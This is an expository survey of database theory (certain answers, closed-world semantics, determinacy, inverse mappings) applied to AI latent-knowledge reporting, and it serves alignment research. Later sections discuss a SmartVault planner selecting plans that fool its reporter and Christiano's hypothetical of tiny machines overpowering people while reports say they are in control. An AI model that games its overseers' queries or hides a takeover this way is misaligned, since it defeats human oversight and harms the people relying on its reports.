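An answer is certain if it holds in all these solutions under every valuation. In the copying case, the copy is the only CWA-solution, so every question gets the expected answer. The vault also has only one, J*. Finding certain answers to first-order queries is computationally hard (coNP-complete), but without the closed-world assumption the corresponding problem is undecidable even for copying.

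Hernich (2011), in *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange*, raises two objections. The first is that "there is a guard" ordinarily means at least one, but the closed reading of the alarm rule makes it certain that the vault has exactly one. The second is that the answers can depend on how the rules are written. If the only rule about guards is that anyone whose badge the reader records is a guard, and the reader has recorded Ann in the vault, then the vault certainly has exactly one guard. Adding the rule that wherever the reader records a badge, there is a guard changes nothing logically, because it follows from the first rule. But the canonical solution, which applies every rule to every match, now contains a null as a second guard. The null could stand for Bob, so it is no longer certain that the vault has exactly one guard.

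A later proposal by Libkin and Sirangelo, which Hernich reviews, lets a rule's writer mark each position as open or closed. If the alarm rule leaves the guard open and the place closed, the vault may have any number of guards, and no place without an alarm gets a guard. This marking is inadequate when a rule creates linked facts. If every guard that the alarm rule introduces also holds a key, open marks allow extra guards without keys, and a closed mark on the guard again allows only one guard.

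For rules like the vault's, the solutions that count under Hernich's own semantics, GCWA*, are essentially unions of minimal solutions. One minimal solution has Ann in the vault and another has Bob there, so their union has two guards, but no union puts a diamond in the lobby. GCWA* therefore gives the results one would want for all four questions in the table, with only the answers about diamonds being certain. Logically equivalent mappings always give the same answers, and questions without negation keep their ordinary certain answers. But for some simple mappings and queries, computing the answers is coNP-hard or even undecidable. Hernich gives a polynomial-time method for purely universal questions, such as whether the lobby is free of diamonds, if any two facts that a rule creates together share a null. The vault's rules qualify once we split the glint rule into one rule for Diamond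 and one for In.

Rules within the human vocabulary cause a further problem. In an example from Calautti and colleagues, John lives in Miami, Mary's city is unknown, and a rule adds people who live in the same city to a table of pairs. The query for people who live in different cities returns the pairs missing from that table. No CWA-solution puts John and Mary in the same city, so the query wrongly treats it as certain that they live in different ones. The same would happen with the two guards if the vocabulary had a table of places that share a guard. Calautti and colleagues instead choose a constant for every "there is" and take the smallest instance that obeys the rules under that choice. Since the choice for Mary may be Miami, the false certainty disappears. Deciding whether an answer is certain is then coNP-complete when the human vocabulary's rules are weakly acyclic and undecidable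 in general, but there is a polynomial-time approximation. This approach still gives each alarm exactly one guard, so Hernich's complaint about "exactly one" applies here too.

A more basic difficulty is that Libkin's reason for closing the world doesn't apply to a network. Someone who moves a company's records can reasonably limit their questions to the records that moved, but the owner of the vault wants to know about every diamond the predictor represents, including any that the rules miss.

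### When naive evaluation is correct

Gheerbrant, Libkin and Sirangelo (2013), in *When is Naïve Evaluation Possible?*, give an exact condition that covers both assumptions. Suppose we have a database D with nulls and a yes-or-no query, and we replace each null with its own new constant. Under either assumption, the result is one of the complete databases that D stands for, so a query that is true in all of them is true in this one. Because this database has the same structure as D, naive evaluation on D also returns "true". So if the supply of constants is unlimited, naive evaluation never misses a certain answer, but it can return answers that are not certain.

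To rule that fault out, a query that is true on D must remain true on every complete database that D stands for. A homomorphism leads from D to each of them, and the assumption about the world determines which homomorphisms can occur. Naive evaluation gives the certain answers on every database exactly when all those homomorphisms preserve the query, that is, when none of them takes it from true to false. Gheerbrant and colleagues then identify forms of question that pass this test:

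| Assumption | What may change besides the nulls | Forms of question that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Any facts may appear | "And", "or", "there is" |
| Weak closed world | New facts may appear, but only about values already present | The same, and "for all" |
| Closed world | Nothing | The same, and "everything listed in table R satisfies ..." |

For an open world, the list is complete, because any yes-or-no first-order query that naive evaluation always answers correctly is equivalent to a union of conjunctive queries. For the other two cases, naive evaluation may also always answer some queries outside the list correctly.

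Suppose we know only that two unnamed guards relieve each other, Relieves(N4, N5) and Relieves(N5, N4), and ask whether everyone relieves someone. Naive evaluation returns "true". This answer is certain in a closed world, even if N4 and N5 are the same person, but not in an open world, where there may be a third guard who relieves nobody.

"Is every diamond in the vault?" has the form shown in the table's last row, so naive evaluation can handle it in a closed world. No row includes "different", because two nulls can stand for the same person even in a closed world.

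### What "different" costs

Certain answers to questions with "different" still exist, and one can try to compute them by other means. Fagin and colleagues studied this problem in an open world for unions of conjunctive queries with inequalities such as p ≠ r. They showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if each alternative of the union has at most one inequality, but is coNP-complete if each may have up to two. Unless P = NP, their algorithm disproves an earlier paper's claim that a single inequality already makes the problem hard.

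One inequality is manageable because its denial is an equality rule. "Different people guard the vault and the lobby" fails in some solution if and only if we can impose the rule

Guard(p, vault) ∧ Guard(r, lobby) → p = r

When the chase applies this rule to J*, it merges N2 with N1 and stops. In the resulting solution one person guards both places, so it is not certain that the guards are different. If badge readers had recorded Ann in the vault and Bob in the lobby, the chase would have failed because it cannot equate two different constants, and that failure would prove that the two places have different guards. With two inequalities, the denial is "p = r or p = s", so the chase has to try both alternatives at every match, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

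This method finds answers that comparing names would miss. Suppose the unnamed N6 reports to both Ann and Bob, and we ask whether anybody reports to someone other than themselves. N6 could be Ann or Bob but not both, so the answer is certainly yes, although neither reporting relationship establishes it alone.

No fixed database query can replace the chase here. Fagin and colleagues prove that for a certain simple conjunctive query with one inequality, no first-order query on the canonical universal solution returns the certain answers. Intuitively, one merger can force another along a chain of any length, but a fixed first-order query can follow a chain only up to a fixed length. A system that stores a universal solution and runs ordinary SQL queries on it will therefore get some questions about difference wrong, however they are rewritten.

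### True, false and unknown

If exact answers are too expensive, a translator can settle for sound ones. Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, shows how to do this for every first-order query in a closed world. Every statement gets the value 1 (certainly true), 0 (certainly false) or ½ (unknown), starting from two rules:

- A fact gets 1 if it is in the table, 0 if no valuation could make it match a row of the table, and ½ otherwise.
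- An equation gets 1 if both sides are the same symbol, 0 if they are different constants, and ½ otherwise.

"And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" turns v into 1 − v. "There is" takes the largest value over all the symbols in the database, and "for all" takes the smallest. Libkin proves that if the result is 1, the answer is certain, and if it is 0, the negation is certain. A result of ½ guarantees nothing. The method takes about as much computation as ordinary query evaluation.

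On J*, "different people guard the vault and the lobby" gets ½ because N1 = N2 gets ½. "One person guards both places" also gets ½, whereas naive evaluation returns a misleading "false". "The lobby is free of diamonds" gets 1 because the only row of In concerns the vault, and no valuation maps the vault to the lobby. Once the motion sensor adds In(N3, lobby), the value correctly drops to ½.

SQL also has a value for "unknown", but uses it inconsistently. An inner query drops rows whose condition is unknown as well as rows whose condition is false, and a "not" around that query then turns both into "true". This is how an employee could appear on the list of people without parking permits even though the name missing from a permit might be hers.

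To stay sound, the method gives up some correct answers. "Every diamond is in the vault" is certain in a closed world, but the method gives it only ½. The rules don't determine what the null N1 is, so it is unknown whether N1 is a diamond and whether it is in the vault, and the method combines these two unknowns into a third. It doesn't use the fact that N1 could be a diamond only by being o17, which is in the vault. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) reviews tests of a related scheme. In one, rewritten queries usually ran only 1–4% slower than the originals. In another, all the answers returned were correct, but the share of correct answers found fell quickly as more data went missing. A translator that leaves many nulls would often have to reply "unknown".

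The guarantee also fails in an open world, where the absence of a matching row doesn't prove that a fact is false. In Libkin's open-world version, a fact is never certainly false, the truth value of a "there is" statement never falls below ½, and that of a "for all" statement never rises above ½. A translator that follows these rules could still report that Ann and Bob are different people, but never that something is absent.

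### The odds in favour of naive answers

It may seem too strict to stop the reporter from saying "different guards" when the risk of error is small. Suppose that k people are available and that every way of assigning them to N1 and N2 is equally likely. The same person fills both places in k of the k² assignments, so the guards differ with probability 1 − 1/k. With 100 people that is 99%, and it tends to 1 as k grows.

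A theorem of Libkin's, which Console and colleagues present, shows that the guards are typical. Number the possible constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. For a query Q, a database D and a possible answer a, let μₖ(Q, D, a) be the share of valuations into the first k constants under which a really is an answer. The limit

μ(Q, D, a) = lim μₖ(Q, D, a) as k → ∞

is always 0 or 1 for first-order queries, and it is 1 exactly when naive evaluation returns a. This is a *zero-one law*: naive answers are almost certainly true, and all others are almost certainly false. It is the best defence that naive evaluation has, and SQL has no such defence. Console and colleagues give a short query with two nested negations for which SQL returns an answer whose probability is 0.

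The law assumes that values for the nulls are drawn independently and evenly from an unlimited supply. If the roster lists only Ann and Bob, the probability that the guards differ falls to ½. In general, when the data must satisfy constraints, the limit still exists but can be any rational number from 0 to 1. Relations between the unknowns also matter. If the museum always gives both posts to one person at night, the guards never differ at night, however many people it employs. The rules may omit this because nobody thought to write it down.

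The law also covers only the values of nulls. It assumes the list of facts is complete, so it gives no probability that the lobby contains a second diamond.

Rare wrong answers still matter when there is an adversary. A thief who benefits from there being only one guard will come on a night when there is only one, however few such nights there are. The SmartVault can produce the same effect without a thief. If its search procedure selects plans for which the reporter gives reassuring answers, it will tend to find the rare cases in which a naive answer is reassuring and false.

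### Questions about safety

Many of the questions people most want to ask an AI system are negative or universal. "Nobody has tampered with anything" is ¬∃x Tampered(x), and "the system pursues only the goals we gave it" is a universal statement. The theorems apply to a network only by analogy, but the analogy suggests how a reporter could answer such questions wrongly even with a correct mapping.

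Suppose the reporter looks for signs of tampering, finds none and replies "no tampering". If the human vocabulary has no constraints and some machine state would make tampering certain, then by the pooling argument no state makes its absence certain in an open world. The reply therefore depends on the closed-world assumption that the rules pick up everything in the machine state that people would call tampering. Training a probe on known kinds of tampering gives little support for this assumption, because the worrying plans are the ones nobody thought to label. An honest reply could be "I found no tampering of the kinds I can recognise". The reporter could also give what Libkin calls *maybe answers*, which hold under at least one valuation, so that an owner who prefers false alarms to missed thefts knows when to look.

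Sometimes we can replace a negative question with positive ones. Suppose the vault has forty sensors, the human vocabulary gives each sensor exactly one status, and the mapping can derive "intact" directly from the machine state rather than from the absence of an alarm. "Sensor 1 is intact, and sensor 2 is intact, and so on up to 40" uses only "and", so naive evaluation answers it correctly even in an open world. If the answer is yes, none of the forty is damaged, since no sensor has two statuses. But this guarantee covers only the listed sensors. If a thief hangs a screen in front of the camera, all forty sensors are still intact, including the camera, so the answer doesn't reveal the screen.

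## Whether the machine's state settles the question, and what translation loses

The forty sensors miss the screen because nobody put it on the list. Other questions fail because the machine state contains no answer to them, so no mapping could supply one. A short test identifies these questions. Let W be the set of worlds under consideration, and let e take each world to the machine state it produces. The state *settles* a question q if, for all worlds w and w′ in W,

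e(w) = e(w′) implies q(w) = q(w′)

Suppose two worlds produce the same state but the question has different answers in them. A translator that sees only the state must reply the same way in both, so it is wrong in at least one. If there is no such pair, some function r from states to answers is always right, because it can give each state the answer that holds in all the worlds producing it.

| World | Machine state | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Does the museum own it? |
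|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The diamond is in place | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The diamond is in place, but the museum sold it yesterday | A | Yes | No |
| 3. A thief hung a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and took the stone | B | No | Yes |
| 4. A thief took the stone in plain view | C | No | Yes |

The encoder e maps worlds 1 and 2 to the same state, A, because the sale doesn't affect the pictures. The state still settles whether the diamond is on the pedestal, with r(A) = yes and r(B) = r(C) = no. State A does not settle who owns the diamond, because the owner differs between worlds 1 and 2. A translator can answer the ownership question in states B and C but has to leave it unanswered in state A.

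The latest camera picture looks the same in worlds 1, 2 and 3. State B differs from state A only because the predictor also received earlier pictures, which showed the thief at work. The network computes its state from its inputs, so identical inputs give identical states. The complete inputs therefore settle every question the state settles, and perhaps more. The reason to read the state is that the answer may be much easier to extract from it than from the inputs.

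Even when a predictor is 99% sure that a theft happened, its state doesn't settle the question, because the same state also arises in rare worlds without a theft. Given a mapping, the state settles only the machine's probability for the theft.

The test is also too easy to pass when activations are continuous. Two different videos hardly ever produce identical activations, so a fact that changes a single pixel may count as settled. To apply the test to a real network, researchers must decide how close two states must be to count as the same, and how complicated r may be. Showing that a question is unsettled is simpler, since one pair of worlds is enough. Researchers could build two scenes that differ only in the answer and compare the activations.

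### Which worlds count

Whether the machine's state settles the question depends on W. If the museum's statutes forbid it to sell anything, world 2 is ruled out and state A settles who owns the diamond. *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules* (Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example of the same effect. In concrete terms, suppose a log shows that one person phoned or emailed another, but not which. The log doesn't settle whether anyone phoned themselves, because an entry with Ann's name on both sides could be an email. But if everyone who emails themselves also phones themselves, any entry with the same name twice shows that someone did.

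Whether a question is settled can even depend on whether the possible worlds are finite. In another of their examples, retold here for an office, everyone who has a subordinate also has a boss. Beyond that, we know only that somebody reports to somebody. The question is whether the chain of bosses ever runs in a circle. In a finite office it must, because the chain eventually runs out of new people. If infinite offices are possible, the question is unsettled.

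Background knowledge can thus make up for a poor machine state, but the answers are then only as reliable as that knowledge. If somebody breaks the statutes and sells the diamond, a translator that relies on the statutes will still name the museum as the owner.

### Answers that are there but hard to read

Database theorists call this test *determinacy*. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu (2010), in *Views and Queries*, study it for a user who sees only some *views* of a database D, which are the results V(D) of certain fixed queries on D. The views determine a query Q if V(D₁) = V(D₂) implies Q(D₁) = Q(D₂) for all databases D₁ and D₂. A company that has stored some answers might want to know whether they are enough to answer a new question. It might also want to check that the data it publishes doesn't determine something it keeps secret.

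If the views do not determine Q, one can still ask for the certain answers, with the databases that could lie behind the visible results E taking the place of the solutions:

cert(Q, E) = ⋂ { Q(D) : V(D) = E }

Determinacy guarantees that some function maps the visible results to the answer, but that function may be hard to write down. A *rewriting* is a query R on the views such that Q(D) = R(V(D)) for every D. Nash and colleagues ask how powerful a query language must be to contain a rewriting whenever the views determine the query.

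One of their examples can be recast as a security panel with three lists. The first shows everyone who has a key, but stays blank unless somebody has a badge. The second shows everyone who has a key, a badge or both. The third shows everyone who has a badge. Together the lists determine who has a key. If anyone has a badge, the first list gives the answer, and otherwise the second does. But no query on the lists built only from "and", "or" and "there is" can give this answer in every case, because adding names to the lists never removes an answer from such a query. Suppose Ann and Bob have keys and nobody has a badge. The lists are then blank, {Ann, Bob} and blank. If instead Ann has only a key and Bob has only a badge, the lists are {Ann}, {Ann, Bob} and {Bob}. Every name is still on the list where it appeared before, but Bob is no longer a correct answer.

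The panel's second list uses "or", but the same problem can arise when the views and the question are all conjunctive queries. Nash and colleagues report an example by Afrati that we can picture as rooms connected by one-way doors. Write Pₙ(x, y) if there is a way from x to y through exactly n doors, possibly using the same door twice. The machine state records P₃ and P₄ but not the doors themselves. It nevertheless settles P₅:

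P₅(x, y) ↔ ∃z (P₄(x, z) ∧ ∀v (P₃(v, z) → P₄(v, y)))

If a route of five doors leads from x to y, let z be the last room before y. Then z is four doors from x, and any room v that is three doors from z is four doors from y, because one more door leads from z to y. Conversely, suppose some z meets the condition. The first room after x on the way to z is three doors from z, so by the condition it is four doors from y. One door leads from x to that room, so a route of five doors leads from x to y.

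This rewriting needs "for all", and Afrati showed that no conjunctive query can replace it. Allowing "or" or "different" would not help either. Nash and colleagues prove that if conjunctive views determine a conjunctive query, either the rewriting can be a conjunctive query or the answer can shrink when the views grow, as it did on the security panel.

With first-order views and queries on finite databases, answering a query from a view can be arbitrarily hard. Nash and colleagues consider a database that contains a program's input, a complete record of its run, and its output. The view shows the input if the record is correct, and the query asks for the output. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so the input determines the answer. But anyone who sees only the view has to run the program again, whatever it computes. A language that can express all such rewritings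 of queries in terms of views must therefore be able to express every computable query.

Nash and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether views determine the answer to a query when the views and the query may be unions of conjunctive queries. An earlier paper by two of them had claimed an algorithm for plain conjunctive queries, but its proof wrongly assumed that a conjunctive rewriting always exists. The conjunctive case stayed open until Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015), in *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, proved that no such algorithm exists if databases may be infinite. They proved the same for finite databases a year later. Benedikt and colleagues add that when a rewriting exists in these cases, one can say almost nothing about how complex it may have to be.

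Restrictions can make the problem decidable. For conjunctive views and queries, an algorithm can decide whether there is a rewriting that never loses answers when the views grow, and if there is, at least one such rewriting is a conjunctive query. But Benedikt and colleagues show that adding even fairly simple background rules makes this problem undecidable again. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024) studies another restriction, to views that only select rows and drop columns.

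These theorems concern databases of every size, not neural networks. A particular network has a fixed size, so undecidability doesn't carry over directly. As with databases, though, a network's state can contain an answer that is hard to extract. A state that stores the product of two large primes settles what the smaller one is, but no probe will read it off. If a probe fails to find a concept, the state may not settle the question, or the probe may be too simple. A more powerful probe, such as a non-linear one, might find the answer, but it might also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the state.

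### What the human description leaves out

A translator can also lose information from the machine state. One way to measure the loss is by how much of the state a person could recover from its description in human vocabulary. Database researchers have studied this kind of recovery as inverting a schema mapping.

The strictest notion comes from a 2006 paper by Fagin, and *The Structure of Inverses in Schema Mappings* (Fagin and Nash, 2007) develops it further. Let M be a mapping from machine states to human descriptions, and M′ a mapping back. We go from a state I to any of its solutions under M, and from there to any solution under M′. Ideally this would return exactly I, but rules of the kind used for the vault can't achieve that, because their solutions may always contain extra facts. Fagin instead requires that the states that can come back be exactly I and every state that adds facts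 to I.

Such an inverse can exist only if no two states have the same set of solutions. This is the test for a settled question again, with the set of solutions in place of the machine state and "What was the original state?" as the question. Most useful descriptions fail it. Pérez, in *The Inverse*, lists three simple kinds of mapping that have no inverse, which for the vault could look like this:

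- Tracks(x, y) → Present(x). The description drops the column with the location.
- Tracks(x, y) → Present(x) ∧ Occupied(y). The description lists the objects and the occupied places, but not which object is where.
- Glints(x) → Jewel(x) and Sparkles(x) → Jewel(x). The description uses one word for two machine concepts.

People do all of this whenever they describe something, so true inverses are rare.

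Under the first mapping, the machine states Tracks(o17, vault) and Tracks(o17, lobby) have the same solutions, which are all the descriptions that contain Present(o17). These descriptions don't show which of the two states the machine is in, so the mapping has no inverse.

Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2007), in *Quasi-inverses of schema mappings*, introduced a weaker notion that treats states with the same solutions as interchangeable. The return journey has to be right only up to such exchanges. For the dropped column, the rule

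Present(x) → ∃y Tracks(x, y)

is a quasi-inverse. Starting from o17 in the vault, we may come back with o17 in the lobby, but that state has the same solutions. Some mappings lack even a quasi-inverse. Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, in *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings*, give one that we can picture as a record of two-leg journeys. It lists where each journey starts and ends and, separately, which places served as stopovers.

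In *The Recovery of a Schema Mapping* (2009), Arenas, Pérez and Riveros instead require only that the way back, M′, recover *sound* information, meaning that it never excludes the true state. M′ is a *recovery* of M if every state I that has a solution under M is among the states that can come back when we start from I. The fewer other states can come back, the more informative the recovery. A *maximum recovery* is at least as informative as every other recovery.

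Their example is a company whose database records where employees live and work and who drives. A mapping puts employees on a shuttle-bus list if they live and work in different places and don't drive. If a name is on the list, it is sound to conclude that the person lives somewhere and works somewhere, and more informative to add that the two places differ. The maximum recovery adds that the person doesn't drive. It would be unsound to conclude that the person lives and works in the same place.

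For the dropped column, the possibilities include these:

| Way back from the description | Is it a recovery? |
|---|---|
| No rule at all | Yes, but it excludes nothing and so is useless |
| Present(x) → ∃y Tracks(x, y) | Yes, and it is a maximum recovery |
| Present(x) → Tracks(x, vault) | No, because it excludes the true state if the machine tracks o17 to the lobby |

The mapping that merges two concepts also has a maximum recovery, but it has to be written with "or", as in "if something is a jewel, it glints or it sparkles." Arenas and colleagues prove that every mapping made of source-to-target dependencies has a maximum recovery, and they give an exponential-time algorithm for computing one. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proposed reverse mapping is a recovery.

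The theorems don't cover networks, but if applied to one, a maximum recovery would express the most that a person can conclude about the machine's state from a translator's report. A poor recovery isn't necessarily a problem. If an owner only wants to know whether the diamond exists, it doesn't matter that the translation omits its location. The loss matters when two states have the same description but differ in something the owner cares about.

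### Tiny machines

Christiano describes losses of this kind in the map c from the machine's trajectories to human ones. Suppose an AI models bacteria and the people who question it don't. Then c discards the information about which bacteria live where and keeps only that Alice is "sick" and that sickness takes an unpredictable course. If people lacked even the concept of sickness, Alice's cough would look like noise to them.

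His more worrying example is a plan that involves building tiny machines for which people have no concept. After translation by c, the first part of the trajectory shows people in charge as usual, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines are steering the future. If people ask "Are we in control of the situation?", the answer is yes. The predictor has the facts right and c works as intended, but c gives the same description to the start of this trajectory and to the start of one without the machines, much as the mapping with the dropped column gave one description to two locations.

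Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He later came to think it is probably tolerable, as long as people can otherwise keep up with their AI. His main reason is that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that everyone takes to be random, so that people choose to make more paperclips. People could detect this without understanding the machines, because they can express in their own terms the fact that the supposedly random events lead to more paperclips.

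The argument is strongest for complete trajectories. If the machines eventually take over, the later part of the trajectory differs in human terms from that of a harmless one, so c no longer translates the two identically. People should then ask "Will we still be in control in fifty years?" rather than "Are we in control?" That helps only if the machine state determines the answer to the later question, and a predictor that forecasts a few weeks ahead may not model anything so distant.

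Christiano replies that an AI that is causing the trouble, or that could prevent it, must be reasoning about long-term consequences in some form, so people can aim their questions at that reasoning. If computers made of the tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either reason about what those computers will do or simulate them, and in both cases it has knowledge to translate. This reply covers deliberate harm well, but not a side effect that no part of the system has worked out, such as machines that slowly poison the soil. Strictly, that would be ignorance and not a loss in translation, but the owner would receive the same reassuring answer.

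The paperclip example also depends on asking the right question. If each event has a 51% chance of favouring paperclips instead of 50%, it takes about 10,000 events for the bias to differ from chance by two standard errors. People must also know which events favour paperclips. The AI could sort the events for them, but only if someone thinks to ask about paperclips. Answering "no" to the general question of whether anything is biasing people's thinking requires the same closed-world assumption as answering "no tampering". Christiano's argument may therefore reduce the loss in c only by relying on questions that are hard to answer soundly.

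He also doesn't require people to understand everything now. They need to stay safe, deliberate well and have the AI preserve their options. In time they will learn about the tiny machines and can decide what to do. This seems reasonable for harms that people can undo or prevent later. But if the tiny machines could suffer, people would find out too late to help those that already had.

A translator can avoid some of the loss by using nulls. Christiano points out that people can represent something like "something is weird with Alice that makes her cough" without knowing what it is. In logical form, this could be

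∃z (Inside(z, Alice) ∧ Causes(z, cough))

Here the null stands for something the human vocabulary has no name for, and the facts about it describe its effects. A reporter could treat the tiny machines the same way and reply that the plan builds something that could disable the guards and that people have no word for. Christiano makes a related suggestion for a case where Alice has unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill. The AI could explain what is unusual about the case instead of rounding it to "sick" or "not sick", even if it can't convey its whole model.

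## When examples are enough to fix the mapping

A reporter that puts nulls in the right places still needs correct rules. For a neural network, researchers have to infer these rules from labelled cases, such as scenes where they know the guards' locations. Usually many mappings fit the labels equally well, and training returns one of them.

Suppose that in every labelled scene the alarms and the lights were on in the same places, and each of those places had a guard. Both of these rules then fit:

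M₁: AlarmOn(y) → ∃p Guard(p, y)

M₂: AlarmOn(y) ∧ LightOn(y) → ∃p Guard(p, y)

In a new machine state, the alarm and the light are on in the vault, but only the alarm is on in the lobby. M₁ guarantees a guard in each place, while M₂ guarantees one only in the vault. Since the examples fit both rules equally well, only the guard in the vault should count as certain.

In general, let C be the set of all mappings, within some family of candidates, that fit the examples E. An answer is guaranteed only if it holds for every mapping in C and every solution under that mapping:

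certain(q, I, E) = ⋂_{M ∈ C} ⋂ { q(J) : J is a solution for I under M }

The inner intersection is Fagin and colleagues' definition of certain answers. The outer one follows the "unanimity principle" from *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016). Combining the two is an extension of the published definitions, so theorems about either one don't automatically hold for the combination.

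"Someone guards the vault" passes both intersections. "Someone guards the lobby" fails the outer one because of M₂, and "Ann guards the vault" fails the inner one under either rule. If no mapping fits the examples, C is empty and every answer is trivially certain, as it is when a source has no solution. A translator therefore has to check first that at least one mapping fits.

### Which mappings examples can fix

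With enough examples, C might shrink until all its members are logically equivalent. The outer intersection then makes no difference, and the ordinary theory applies. In database theory, a set of examples *uniquely characterizes* a mapping within a family if the mapping fits the examples and is logically equivalent to every other member of the family that fits them.

An example here is a pair of a source instance and a target instance. It is positive if the target is a solution for the source, negative if it isn't, and universal if the target is a universal solution, which contains only what the rules force. Alexe, ten Cate and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing Schema Mappings via Data Examples*, found positive and negative examples too weak to yield interesting unique characterizations. Under the alarm rule, for instance, a scene with an alarm in the vault and Ann on guard there is a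 positive example, but it also fits a mapping with no rules, because solutions may contain more than the rules require. The universal example pairs AlarmOn(vault) with Guard(N1, vault), which shows that somebody must guard the vault and that nothing else follows.

What universal examples can achieve depends on the form of the rules. In a LAV ("local-as-view") rule, the left side is a single source fact, as in M₁. In a GAV ("global-as-view") rule, the right side is a single target fact without "there is", as in each half of the glint rule. GLAV is the general form that covers both.

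Alexe and colleagues proved that, for every LAV mapping, a finite set of universal examples is enough to distinguish it from all other LAV mappings. This is because LAV rules act on one source fact at a time, so the examples only need to show what each kind of fact implies. If the machine vocabulary consisted of Glints, Tracks and AlarmOn, four sources would be enough: Glints(a), AlarmOn(a), Tracks(a, b) and Tracks(a, a). Tracks(a, a) is necessary because a rule might apply only when both columns hold the same value.

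GAV rules can combine several source facts, and some GAV mappings are never fixed, however many examples one collects. Take a rule that marks every sensor as suspect if any device feeds its own signal back to itself:

Feeds(z, z) ∧ Sensor(x) → Suspect(x)

One rule marks every sensor as suspect if some device feeds itself. A second rule does so if there are devices a, b, c and d, not necessarily different, each of which feeds all the later ones. The two rules agree on any state with at most three values. If the second rule applies there, at least two of the four letters stand for the same device, which therefore feeds itself. Conversely, a device that feeds itself can stand for all four letters. But if four different devices feed one another in this order and none feeds itself, only the second rule marks the sensors. Larger examples don't remove the problem, because one can always write a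 rival rule with more letters than the largest example has values.

ten Cate and Dalmau (2020), in *Conjunctive Queries*, restate the exact condition under which examples can fix a GAV mapping. Draw a dot for every variable and every fact on a rule's left side, and connect each variable to the facts that contain it, with two lines if it occurs twice in the same fact. The mapping must be equivalent to one in which every loop in such a drawing passes through a variable that also occurs on the right side. The feedback rule fails, since its loop passes only through z. The two glint rules have no loops and therefore pass. For GAV mappings, positive and negative examples turn out to be as good as universal ones. For LAV mappings they are weaker, and ten Cate and Dalmau show that they can fix a LAV mapping exactly when a similar condition holds for the right sides of its rules.

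The choice of family matters as much as the examples. The lecture slides *Schema Mappings and Data Examples* (ten Cate, 2013) discuss a rule that copies one table into another, E(x, y) → F(x, y). One universal example fixes this rule among LAV mappings and finitely many fix it among GAV mappings, but no finite set fixes it among GLAV mappings. This is again because the more flexible family contains mappings that differ from the rule only on states larger than any of the examples. The vault's rules as a whole are GLAV, and ten Cate and Dalmau say it is an open problem which GLAV mappings a finite set of examples can fix.

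These results apply only to tables. If something similar holds for networks, the undetected differences between mappings would lie in scenes more complicated than any that people had labelled, which are the scenes where people most need a translator. Universal examples would also be hard to obtain, because each one has to list everything the machine state guarantees and nothing more. A person who watches a video and writes "Ann guards the vault" is describing the world, not listing what the machine state guarantees.

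### Choosing examples and choosing cautiously

A learner that can ask for particular examples does better than one that can only use the examples it is given. In a *membership query*, it presents a source and a target and asks whether the target is a solution. In an *equivalence query*, it presents a complete mapping and receives a yes or a counterexample. ten Cate, Dalmau and Kolaitis (2013), in *Learning Schema Mappings*, give an efficient algorithm that uses both kinds of query to learn any GAV mapping exactly. Neither kind is enough alone unless every source table has just one column. *Active Learning of GAV Mappings* reports a working implementation, GAV-Learn. For LAV mappings that meet the condition about loops, ten Cate and Dalmau show that membership queries are enough. Their algorithm starts with a hypothesis that is too weak and strengthens it in small steps.

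In the SmartVault example, people could answer membership queries about scenes they understand. But answering equivalence queries would require someone who could spot any error in a proposed mapping, including errors about scenes nobody can interpret, and there would be little need for a reporter if such a person existed.

When several mappings fit the examples, one of them may still be enough to compute the double intersection. *EIRENE*, by Alexe, ten Cate and colleagues, describes a program that takes universal examples and returns the most general GLAV mapping that fits them. "Most general" means that the rules of every other fitting mapping logically imply the rules of this one. Every solution under another fitting mapping is therefore also a solution under this one, so any answer that is certain under this one is certain under all of them. Its ordinary certain answers are therefore exactly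 the double intersection. If the labelled scenes were given as universal examples, the program would choose M₂ over M₁, because M₁ implies M₂ but not the reverse.

EIRENE can find an equivalent of any GLAV mapping from a suitable finite set of examples, even though no finite set fixes the copying rule among GLAV mappings. These results are compatible because the examples still allow stronger mappings, but EIRENE always picks the candidate that commits to least, which is the right one when the examples are suitable. The usual way of training a translator doesn't favor the mapping that commits to least.

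### The unanimity principle

Khani and colleagues studied programs that translate English questions into database queries. They point out that if somebody asks how many painkillers to take, "don't know" is better than a harmful mistake. Their method guarantees that every answer other than "don't know" is correct, provided the true mapping is among the candidates.

They treat a question as a collection of words and its translation as a collection of *predicates*, the building blocks of a database query. A mapping M assigns to each word zero or more predicates, and the translation of a question combines what M assigns to its words. Given training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a family 𝓜 of mappings, the consistent set is

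C = { M ∈ 𝓜 : M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }

and the safe set consists of the inputs on which all consistent mappings agree:

F = { x : M(x) is the same for every M ∈ C }

The program returns the common output if x is in F, and "don't know" otherwise. If the labels are correct, the true mapping M* fits them, so M* belongs to C. If x is in F, every member of C gives the same output as M*, so the program's answer is guaranteed to be correct. No program with the same guarantee can answer more questions, because outside F at least two consistent mappings disagree, and either could be the true one.

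The proof doesn't require the training questions to resemble the later ones. An adversary who chooses the examples can make F smaller, but can't cause a wrong answer as long as the labels are right.

Their running example has three training questions:

| Question | Predicates |
|---|---|
| area of Iowa | area, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |

Four mappings fit, because the predicate "area" may come from the word "area" or from "of", and "city" may come from "cities" or from "in". Now somebody asks for the "area of Ohio". As collections of words,

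area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa

since "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel. The same sum on the right side of the table gives

{city, OH} − {city, IA} + {area, IA} = {area, OH}

All four mappings give this translation, so the question is safe even though nobody knows which word maps to which predicate. "Area in Ohio" isn't safe, because its translation contains OH along with "area", "city", both or neither, depending on the mapping.

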